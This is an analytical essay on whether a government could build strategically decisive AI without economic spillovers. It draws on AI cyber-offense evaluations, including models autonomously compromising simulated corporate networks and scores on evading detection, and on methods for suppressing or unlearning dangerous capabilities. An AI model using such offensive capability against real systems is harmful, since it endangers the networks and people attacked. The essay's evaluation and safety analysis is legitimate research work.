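Unlike a chess player, a state that is losing can change the terms of the competition. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that many countermeasures need little technology. A country can hang netting over roads to hide its missile trucks, build decoy trucks, play recordings of submarines underwater, or drive its trucks faster so the attacker has to search a larger area.

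The narrow task of finding trucks would then become an open-ended research problem. A program trained on pictures of existing trucks would have to recognise disguised ones and ignore convincing fakes. Its owner would have to work out what the rival had changed, predict the next change and design a response, which might involve optics one month and logistics the next.

Even a game with fixed rules gives an opponent some room to adapt. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was superhuman against ordinary opponents. He had studied its weaknesses and used a tactic that researchers had discovered with another program.

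From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. According to Winter-Levy, the Navy succeeded partly because the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The American advantage lasted for years but was never large enough for a disarming strike.

AI might leave a rival less time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers it likely that constant innovation could preserve the ability to retaliate, but notes that major weapons change slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, fixing it might be impractical. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, is more pessimistic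 and argues that nuclear weapons only give a state without comparable AI more time. Lalwani also accepts that very rapid AI progress could change the prospects for deterrence.

A state with better AI could win by inventing things faster than its rival can respond, but it would need a system that is good at inventing, and such a system would have many civilian uses. Human engineers could instead do the inventing and retrain a narrow system after each change, but they would work no faster than the rival's engineers. The rival's ability to adapt is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a narrow system could win a long contest. That reason doesn't apply if a narrow system can win with one sudden attack, before the rival knows it has anything to adapt to.

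### The system that designs the weapon

The other main reply is that somebody has to design the weapon, and an AI system that could do the research would be economically valuable even if the weapon were not.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives an example of how this could happen. Pimpale worries more about deterrence than Lalwani and Winter-Levy do, because AI could make military equipment much cheaper for the leading country. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If automated engineering cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker would run out first, and missile defence would become practical.

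The savings would have to come from many kinds of work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and functions such as finance, law and sales make up another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing and launching what they sell. If spending on interceptors were divided similarly and AI eliminated every cost except production, a $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3.1 million. Even the tenfold saving that Pimpale thinks possible by the mid-2030s would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the price of the missile.

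Larger savings would require cheaper production and components. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. A star tracker can cost more than $100,000, even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over a small production run. AI that removed such costs throughout the supply chain would also make commercial satellites cheaper, and probably aircraft and medical equipment too. A state that relied on these savings to afford its weapon would therefore need an economically valuable AI system.

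*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a more general version of the reply. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that superhuman performance could come from many specialised AI services instead of one all-purpose agent. One service might translate documents and another design engines. Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, so a finished service could be extremely good at its task but unable to learn a new one.

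Drexler's collection of services is general because it includes "the service of developing new services". A defence ministry could order only military services, which seems to favour the narrow system. But if it also had the service that develops new ones, it could ask for a program to track missiles and then one to do company accounts. Without that service, the ministry would have a fixed set of tools and would need people to replace them whenever the rival adapted.

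The reply does not apply if people design the weapon themselves. Engineers built Stuxnet and nuclear weapons without general AI, and nuclear weapons have little civilian value. An AI designer can also be narrow. AlphaDev improved computer programs but could not have designed a submarine. Engineers and narrow design tools are less likely to produce a decisive weapon, though, because a capable rival has them too and may discover the same weapon or prepare a defence against it. A state that wants a weapon far beyond its rival's reach has more reason to use a general research system.

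### Discarding the research system

A government could use a general research system to design its weapon and then lock the system away or delete it. Either way, it would have built an economically valuable system, which is all that the claim of inevitability requires. The system would keep its potential economic value if it were locked away. Deletion would destroy that value, but the government's engineers would still know how to build another system.

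How safely the government could do without the research system depends on its rival. If the rival survived the first attack and adapted, the government would need the system to design the next weapon. If the first attack brought permanent victory, the government could manage without the system, but it would also no longer need to hide it from a rival.

A victorious government might still have other reasons to delete the system. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that the few people in charge of it could escape democratic restraints. If the government feared either outcome, it might keep only the weapon. The country would then have used an immensely valuable machine to defeat its rival, but its civilian economy would be much as it was before.

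## Can training give a model strategic ability without economic ability?

A government that wanted only victory could try to train a model in strategy alone. Nobody has publicly shown how to do this with a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Developers have had some success with a different task, keeping a dangerous skill weak in an otherwise commercially useful model. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, which is a denial capability and is also closely related to ordinary programming.

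### How a model gets its abilities

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers in two main stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Knowing some chemistry helps to predict the next line of a chemistry paper, and understanding a program helps to predict the fix that follows a bug report. The network therefore picks up many skills that nobody chose individually.

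In the second stage, the developer trains the model to be useful. The model first learns to imitate good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Companies publish few details about this training. For Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in July 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* mentions little more than public and proprietary data, including websites and text that other models generated, followed by training on a written set of values.

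*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives few details about training. It mentions public and proprietary data, including websites and text that other models generated, followed by training on a written set of values.

A model tends to gain skills together because it uses the same parameters for every task. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to test its guesses while it repairs software, the model can also test its guesses while it attacks software. Some skills also require others. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and writing one requires knowing how to program, read code, and understand how computers manage memory. The dependence is mostly one-way, since many good programmers have never written an exploit.

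### Hacking as a by-product

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. It attributes the model's hacking skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which it says also made the model better at repairing flaws.

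One test used known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the damage on five tiers. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third tier, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does, on ten fully patched targets.

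The model could have learned a lot about hacking in pretraining, because public text and code contain security manuals, bug reports and published exploits. "Did not explicitly train" may only mean that nobody set it hacking tasks afterwards.

The case also leaves open whether a government that sets out to build a hacker must get a programmer, since it shows only that a company that builds a better programmer gets a better hacker. Narrower tools offer better evidence on that question. A fuzzer is a program that feeds millions of random inputs to other software and watches for crashes. It has little use outside software testing, so it's the kind of narrow system a government interested only in strategy might hope for. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had missed despite running the faulty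 line five million times. The flaw would have been hard to use in an attack, but the example suggests that general skill at understanding code helps find flaws that a specialised tool misses.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure skill at writing exploits. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

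The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, a strategist who only needed to find flaws could use a much less valuable model, though writing exploits would still take a stronger one.

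### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out many such steps in sequence on a simulated network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

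OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from a second company, soon reached a similar level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it averaged 71.4% on the expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results from the hardest one, which simulates a better-protected company and has no planted way in. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

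Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the company's corporate, management and research systems were separate, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the network ran automated protection software. The models' only objective was to take control of the research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled version of the password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

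The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which matters more here than their speed. They drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Software companies pay research engineers to do much the same work, so it's hard to see how a system that can do it could be useless to them.

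The results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended government network. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports separate tests that found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

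Hacking ability has also grown at about the same pace as programming ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimates of the hacking trend are consistent with the software engineering trend estimated by METR, a non-profit research group. METR's measure has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or roughly sevenfold each year.

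### Is there one general ability?

If strategic and economic abilities both depended on a single underlying ability, training could not easily separate them. Statisticians call a single variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests a general factor.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index treats AI models in this way. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, explains in *Claude Mythos #3*, it combines a wide variety of benchmarks using item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In a simple version of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

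p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units more able scores 88%. Each model has only one value of C, which has to account for its scores in mathematics, programming and everything else.

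Models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the index rose along a clear trend until Mythos Preview, which exceeded that trend. The model was therefore ahead in general ability as well as in hacking, as one would expect if Anthropic is right about where the hacking skill came from.

However, an index with one value of C assumes a general factor and doesn't test for one. Even a strong correlation between scores could have another cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, models' scores may rise together because newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and data, and because companies train them on everything their customers might pay for. Scores from such models can't show what would happen if a developer tried to improve one ability and suppress the rest.

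Many results also show uneven improvement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom thezvi quotes, argued that Mythos Preview was "tuned to particular things" because it was no better at biology than the model before it. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evasion, or avoiding detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not. One hacking skill can evidently improve a great deal while a related one barely changes. A strategist mainly needs to know how wide a developer can make such gaps on purpose.

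### Holding back one skill

While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with creating a gap of this kind by reducing the model's hacking ability but not its other abilities. The Decoder reports that the model scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about office documents, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. However, comparing successive models can't show how much of this difference in improvement came from the experiment.

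Anthropic left hacking tasks out of training for its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but hacking ability still rose. In *It was in the system card*, the blogger onyxdigital gives Anthropic's results for 250 attempts by each model to exploit Firefox flaws. Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4%, and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in 88.4%.

In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% against 80%) but produced working exploits in only 4 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). Finding flaws is part of ordinary programming, so a developer could hardly remove that skill from a model it sells to programmers. Exploitation is more specialised and seems easier to hold back.

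Despite this weakness, Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 or ahead of it on many general evaluations, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Two models can therefore be about equally useful to a business but differ a good deal as weapons. Training tasks may not be the main reason for the difference, though, because Mythos models are larger and Mythos Preview became good at exploitation without explicit training in it.

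### One model in two forms

The clearest commercial example of separating hacking from other abilities relies on safeguards outside the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable passes requests about hacking or biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, identify which requests to pass on. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8, even though the underlying model was far more capable.

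A government could also reverse this arrangement, using classifiers to block everything except military requests. The system would then appear purely military to its users. But switching off the classifiers would make its commercial abilities available again, so the arrangement would lower only its realised economic value.

### Taking knowledge out of a model

To reduce potential value, a developer would have to keep abilities out of the parameters or remove them afterwards. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

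*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main study of the first approach, which is to filter the pretraining data. The researchers used an automated pipeline to remove text on dual-use biology, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered text had much less of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filter was crude. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, acknowledges in a summary also titled *Deep Ignorance* that the filter removed a significant amount of harmless text too, and expects better filters to remove far less.

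The second approach, unlearning, tries to erase an ability from a finished model through further training. It costs much less than training a new model from scratch, but the ability tends to come back easily. According to *Deep Ignorance*, earlier methods that modify a finished model had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training aimed at undoing them. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

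The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in a prompt, for example through a search tool, because they had kept the ability to read and apply it.

Filtering has been less durable in models that work with biological sequences than in those that work with ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) finds that further training can restore excluded knowledge to models trained on genetic sequences, and that traces of it remain in the models even before that training. In October 2026, AISI similarly reported that filtering was effective and selective for protein models but did not necessarily survive further training. This may be because harmless and dangerous organisms share much of their biology, so a model that learns about one kind also learns something about the other.

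### Removing the economic abilities instead

All of these methods start with a useful model and weaken a dangerous ability. To make a purely strategic model, a developer would have to do the reverse, removing the useful abilities and keeping the dangerous ones. There appears to be no public experiment that tries this, and no public test of whether tuning a model for defence work makes it worse at commercial work.

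Filtering training data to remove a model's economic ability while keeping its strategic ability would probably be much harder than filtering out dangerous biology. Text about dangerous biology is a small part of what people have written, so a developer can discard it and still have plenty left to train on. Economically useful text includes most writing on programming, engineering, medicine, law, business and science. A model trained without it might not learn to reason well enough to plan a campaign.

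Economic ability is also hard to remove because strategic skills can depend on commercially valuable ones. Suppose that breaking into a network requires knowledge of attack techniques and the ability to read and write code. Removing only the attack techniques would leave a good programmer, but removing the coding ability would also leave the model unable to break into networks. A developer could remove some commercial skills with less risk to strategic ability, such as drafting advertisements or preparing tax returns, but a model that lost only those would still be worth a great deal.

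The biology experiments also suggest that the removed abilities would be easy to recover. If the government used unlearning to suppress commercial skills, brief further training might restore them. Filtering would be more durable, but the model could still read an accounting manual in its prompt, just as the filtered biology models could use search results. A system that is good at learning about unfamiliar enemies would probably learn well about an unfamiliar business too.

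A government might avoid these problems by never giving the model general knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess this way, through practice alone, and hacking suits this method better than most kinds of warfare do because a simulated computer network can run the same software as a real one. A system that had practised only in simulated networks might become a strong hacker that couldn't write a sentence. But the models that solved Zero Energy drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating systems that people had written down, and a system without that knowledge would have to rediscover it by trial and error. The strongest hacking systems with public results are all general language models.

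Distillation, in which a large model produces examples for a smaller one to learn from, looks more practical. A government could have a general model generate thousands of examples of one military task, such as recognising missile trucks, and train a small network only on those. The small network could be excellent at that task and useless for commercial work. But the government would have to keep the general model to train a new small network whenever the rival changed its trucks.

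## What did earlier military programmes do for the civilian economy?

Some earlier military programmes transformed the civilian economy, while others left almost nothing that civilians could use. The difference depended largely on how many other tasks the technology could do and whether companies and universities could obtain it. Civilian uses have therefore never been inevitable, but general tools have led to them far more reliably than weapons have.

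### Nuclear weapons and reactors

The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb in about three years. The bomb has never had a civilian market, although both superpowers looked for one. Between 1961 and 1973, the US government carried out 27 nuclear tests to see whether explosions could dig canals or release natural gas. Soviet engineers set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions, a few of them to put out fires at gas wells. The explosions left radioactive contamination, and neither programme led to an industry.

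The nuclear reactor came from the same science as the bomb but had a very different history. A bomb releases its energy almost instantly, whereas a reactor releases it slowly as heat, which a power station can turn into electricity. A team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. By August 1946, a wartime reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals.

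Nuclear electricity took longer to develop. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, by the economist Vernon Ruttan (2006), traces the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to the US Navy's decision in 1950 to develop a water-cooled reactor for a submarine. Shippingport opened in 1957, 15 years after Fermi's experiment. By 1962, seven prototype power stations of various designs were running, but the industry soon settled on two water-cooled designs. By the end of the 1970s, concerns about safety, health and the environment had stopped the industry's expansion in the United States. In 2004, reactors supplied 20% of American electricity but only 8% of all the energy the country used, according to *Review article*, the economist Jurgen Brauer's (2007) critical assessment of Ruttan's book.

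The Manhattan Project needed reactors to make plutonium, so a government that wanted only bombs still learned part of what a nuclear power industry would need to know. Creating that industry took another decade of engineering on reactors built to generate power.

### Integrated circuits for the Minuteman missile

An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Engineers at the private companies Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, but the first versions cost too much for most civilian products. The US Air Force could afford them and used them in the guidance computer for the Minuteman II, a nuclear missile that first flew in 1964, because they made the computer smaller, lighter and more reliable.

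According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American firms made in 1962, mainly for Minuteman and the Apollo spacecraft. By 1968, its share had fallen to 37% and the average price of a circuit from $50 to less than $3. Early military orders helped bring the price down because manufacturers learn as they produce. If each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by a quarter, ten doublings cut it by about 94%, which would bring $50 down to $2.80.

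The orders also spread knowledge. Ruttan describes a policy of "second sourcing", under which the armed forces wanted more than one supplier for each part, so an inventor often had to share a design with a competitor. Hearing aids with integrated circuits went on sale in 1964, and pocket calculators followed in the early 1970s.

Civilians could use the circuits in the Minuteman missile, though not the missile itself, because a circuit that performs logical operations works just as well in a calculator. Private inventors created the technology, but the Minuteman programme gave them a wealthy first customer and so made circuits cheap sooner.

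### ARPANET

In the 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for computers at universities and research companies, which had no easy way to share them. It commissioned a network, the ARPANET, to connect the computers. The network broke each message into small packets, sent them by whatever routes were available, and reassembled them at the destination. The first computers joined in 1969. A public demonstration in October 1972 convinced sceptics in the computer and telephone industries that the method could work commercially.

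The network's large civilian benefits took about 25 years to arrive. In 1982, the Pentagon decided to move its operational traffic to a separate network. Private companies had taken over most of the remaining system by the mid-1990s, and the Netscape browser brought in the general public from 1994. According to Ruttan, neither the Pentagon sponsors nor the designers had foreseen that people would mainly use the network for personal and commercial email.

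ARPANET's packets could carry any kind of data, so people could use the network for unforeseen purposes, such as sending personal letters, without redesigning it. The people who built and used it were mostly academics, who published their methods and taught them to students. A secret strategic project would produce a system as general as ARPANET, but its builders would not share their methods in this way.

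### GPS

Civilians who use GPS rely on the same system that the military built. The US Department of Defense approved the project in 1973 to guide its forces and weapons, launched the first satellite in 1978 and declared the system fully operational in 1995. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock, and a receiver compares signals from at least four satellites to calculate its location.

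Surveyors were using GPS in the 1980s, before all the satellites were in orbit. Drivers, farmers and telephone companies followed as receivers became cheaper and the government lifted restrictions on the civilian signal. A 2019 study by the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, most of it after 2010.

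GPS satellites can serve additional users at no extra cost, and many activities depend on knowing where something is or exactly what time it is. Banks use the signal to timestamp transactions, and electricity companies use it to synchronise their grids.

GPS also gives reason to doubt that a government could avoid creating economic value simply by building something narrow. The satellites do only one thing, but most industries need it. A narrow AI system would have no economic value only if its output had no civilian use. This is plausible for a system that picks out missile trucks in photographs, but much less so for one that translates intercepted messages.

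### Soviet military research

For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union matched the West in many kinds of weapon. It launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite in 1957, and built formidable tanks, fighters and submarines. Civilians got some benefit from this work. In 1954, it opened the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, at Obninsk. But the civilian results were poor for a country that probably spent more than a tenth of its output on defence. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's computers instead of relying on their own designs. By most estimates, productivity had stopped growing by the early 1980s.

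The technologies can't explain this, since American engineers were also working on rockets, reactors and computers. Soviet research institutes kept secrets even from one another. An engineer with a good idea could not leave to start a company. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and introducing a new product could make them miss those targets. Defence factories did make civilian goods, including nearly all Soviet television sets, but these were a sideline.

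The Soviet armed forces also had first claim on the best engineers and materials, so military research may have harmed civilian industry. It is hard to say how much, because the planned economy also produced poor goods in industries where the army was not competing for talent, such as shoemaking. Either way, Soviet military research had considerable potential economic value that the country never realised.

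### Was war necessary?

Ruttan argues that aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and space technology all depended heavily on military research and purchasing, and that several would have come much later without that support. Private investors rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return, and they can't capture most of the gains from a technology that everyone ends up using.

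Boeing's airliners are one of his main examples. In the late 1940s, Boeing's engineers were considering a commercial jet, but the company doubted that early sales would cover its development cost. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker that could refuel bombers in flight solved the problem, and the 707 followed. The 747 grew out of Boeing's design for a large military transport, which lost a competition to Lockheed's design in 1965.

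Brauer accepts that military money influenced these technologies but doubts that they needed it. Researchers would have wanted to connect their computers anyway, and the government could have given the job to the civilian National Science Foundation. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory proposed a packet network for civilian use in 1965. In aviation, German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914. Brauer suggests that military spending may have diverted engineers from civilian projects and locked industries into designs that suited soldiers. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the aircraft or computers that a peaceful twentieth century would have produced.

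This part of the dispute has little bearing on inevitability. A military agency built the Internet and civilians benefited, even if a civilian agency could have built it instead. Brauer's argument is mainly a reason not to pay for military research in the hope of economic growth.

Brauer's complaint about selection matters more. Ruttan starts with successful technologies and looks for military funding in their history, but a forecast has to be based on the share of military programmes that produce such technologies. That share can be small even if most major technologies have military origins. Suppose governments run 1,000 military programmes and ten each lead to a major civilian technology, while civilian research produces two more. Ten of the twelve technologies, or 83%, then have military origins, but only 1% of the military programmes produced one. Brauer's example of a failure is the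 Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme that began in the 1980s. Ruttan concedes that it has not produced a new general-purpose technology.

Biotechnology is an exception because private foundations and civilian agencies paid for nearly all the early research. Ruttan expected it to be among the most important general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. When American and Soviet defence agencies became interested in biological weapons, they had to turn to university and health laboratories for expertise.

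Ruttan also doubted that military purchasing would again be an important source of revolutionary technologies without a major war. Since the Cold War, defence agencies had moved towards short-term projects, and their purchases had become a smaller part of the economy. Even without a war, a race for superintelligence might restore the motive to fund such technologies, since some of its advocates believe national survival is at stake.

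### The average effect of defence research

Statistical studies avoid the bias of picking famous successes by looking at all defence research, including the failures. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, estimate how government-funded research affects the research that companies fund themselves. They use data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and on individual firms in France.

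A simple correlation between public and private research spending would be misleading, because governments may favour industries that are already thriving or try to rescue ones in trouble. The study therefore relies on the changes in each industry's defence research funding that would be expected from national policy. When a country raises its defence budget after a terrorist attack, for example, aerospace receives more research money than food processing. The attack has little to do with either industry's commercial prospects, so the public money probably caused any later rise in private aerospace research.

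Moretti and colleagues find that a 10% increase in government-funded research raises privately funded research by about 5%, an effect economists call crowding in. In an industry where the government pays for $10 million of research and companies pay for $90 million, another $1 million of public money would bring in roughly $4.5 million of private money.

Productivity also rises modestly. If defence research in an industry grew by 1% of the industry's value added, annual productivity growth might rise from 1% to a little under 1.1%. Private research in the same industry increases abroad as well, which is good for the world economy but a drawback for a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

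Calò, Kramer and Tomasone (2025), in *The Impact of Public Defence R&D Spending on Private R&D Spending*, also find crowding in. In their sample of EU and OECD countries from 1981 to 2023, defence research raised private research spending, patents and output per person. According to a brief from SUERF, a European network of economists, the analysis uses patents as a second measure of innovation in case private research spending and defence budgets influence each other.

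Military research programmes can affect the civilian economy for decades. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, study the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed American research for the Second World War. It spent the most on radar and radar countermeasures, but also supported medical research, including work on penicillin. Gross and Sampat traced all the inventions it funded and compared places and technologies that received more of its support with those that received less. Wartime support created jobs and led to local clusters of inventors and high-tech firms, and these effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

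The wartime money gave these places a head start, and the firms and inventors there then attracted others. The comparison better explains where American innovation took place than how much there was in total, because a growing cluster may draw inventors away from somewhere else.

Military research can also take scientists and equipment away from civilian work, which economists call crowding out. In some data from OECD countries, defence research in public laboratories and universities reduced research by businesses, while civilian public research had no clear effect on it. A country can't train many new physicists in a year, so a large military programme may hire physicists away from other employers. Crooked Timber's *War and Technological Progress* argues more generally that praise for wartime inventions ignores opportunity cost, meaning what the same people and money could have produced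 otherwise.

Military research can stimulate private research or crowd it out, depending on who does it. A firm with a defence contract can use what it learns in its own products, but a government laboratory usually has no products to improve. A superintelligence project that hired leading researchers and confined them to a state laboratory would resemble the case in which private research is crowded out.

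Civilian research also has stronger evidence of economic benefits. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five major American agencies. They estimate that nondefence research had returns of 140% to 210%. In an earlier version, summarised by the Washington think tank ITIF (2024), they found that defence research had no statistically significant effect on productivity. Their explanation was that the results of defence research often reach the public slowly. The finding gives little reason to expect an economic benefit, although it does not prove that the effect was zero.

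In a later paper, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) note that recent efforts to reduce the US deficit cut mainly defence research. They warn that cutting nondefence research instead could harm growth more.

These estimates are averages over many projects, most of them ordinary contracts, so we can't infer from them what one huge, secret project would do. Corona, an American spy satellite programme, was so secret at first that the head of the CIA ordered staff to pass on all details by word of mouth. Yet Ruttan cites two researchers who say that almost every significant digital mapping technology owed something to the secret work of military and intelligence agencies. Even tools as narrow as Corona's cameras can benefit the civilian economy if they improve maps, which have many uses.

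### Weapons and reusable tools

The military technologies that did most for the economy were mainly tools and components that people could apply to one problem after another. A weapon such as a missile, by contrast, does no other work while it is in storage and can be used only once.

During the Second World War, the US Army paid for an electronic computer, the ENIAC, to calculate tables for aiming artillery. Its first program instead simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, and in 1950 meteorologists used it to make the first computer weather forecasts. Changing the program originally meant moving cables and setting switches by hand, which could take days, but it did not require a new machine.

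A general AI system would be even easier to redirect, because a user would only have to change its instructions. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a general-purpose capability that the public can use and improve. It took 15 years to get from Fermi's reactor to the Shippingport power station. An AI system that could research both missile guidance and crop diseases could switch between them in an afternoon, although testing a new crop would still take several seasons.

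The comparison with the ENIAC fits only general systems. A small network trained only to recognise missile trucks is closer in economic potential to a missile part than to a computer.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, make a similar distinction between military technologies. They group radar with electricity and railways as technologies whose benefits spread widely through an economy or an armed force. They put stealth fighters in a separate group, which is strategically important because its technologies are hard for a newcomer to build. A government could therefore hold a valuable military lead in a technology with few wider benefits. However, the benefits would be harder to contain if it sought that lead through general AI research.

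### Electricity and dependence on civilian industry

Electricity is the best-studied case of a general-purpose technology changing warfare. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) calls such a change a general-purpose military transformation. The technology improves many parts of an armed force a little, instead of supplying one decisive weapon. It also makes industry more productive, which lets the country make more arms. The full effects take decades, because people have to invent complementary equipment, learn new skills and reorganise their work.

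The theory also predicts that armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry will gain the most from a general-purpose technology. Military money sometimes supports such a technology in its early years, as it did with the transistor. But civilians have many more uses for it than soldiers do, so most of the later investment, talent and improvement comes from the civilian economy.

Few people guessed what electricity would do for armies and navies. Magazines predicted death rays, and Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and a leading promoter of military electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Within about a decade, navies had difficulty operating without it. Electricity also lit harbours, aimed and fired guns, and carried orders.

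Electricity's effect on factories was just as important. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Production on that scale depended on cheap power, though the increase also came from much higher government spending on aircraft.

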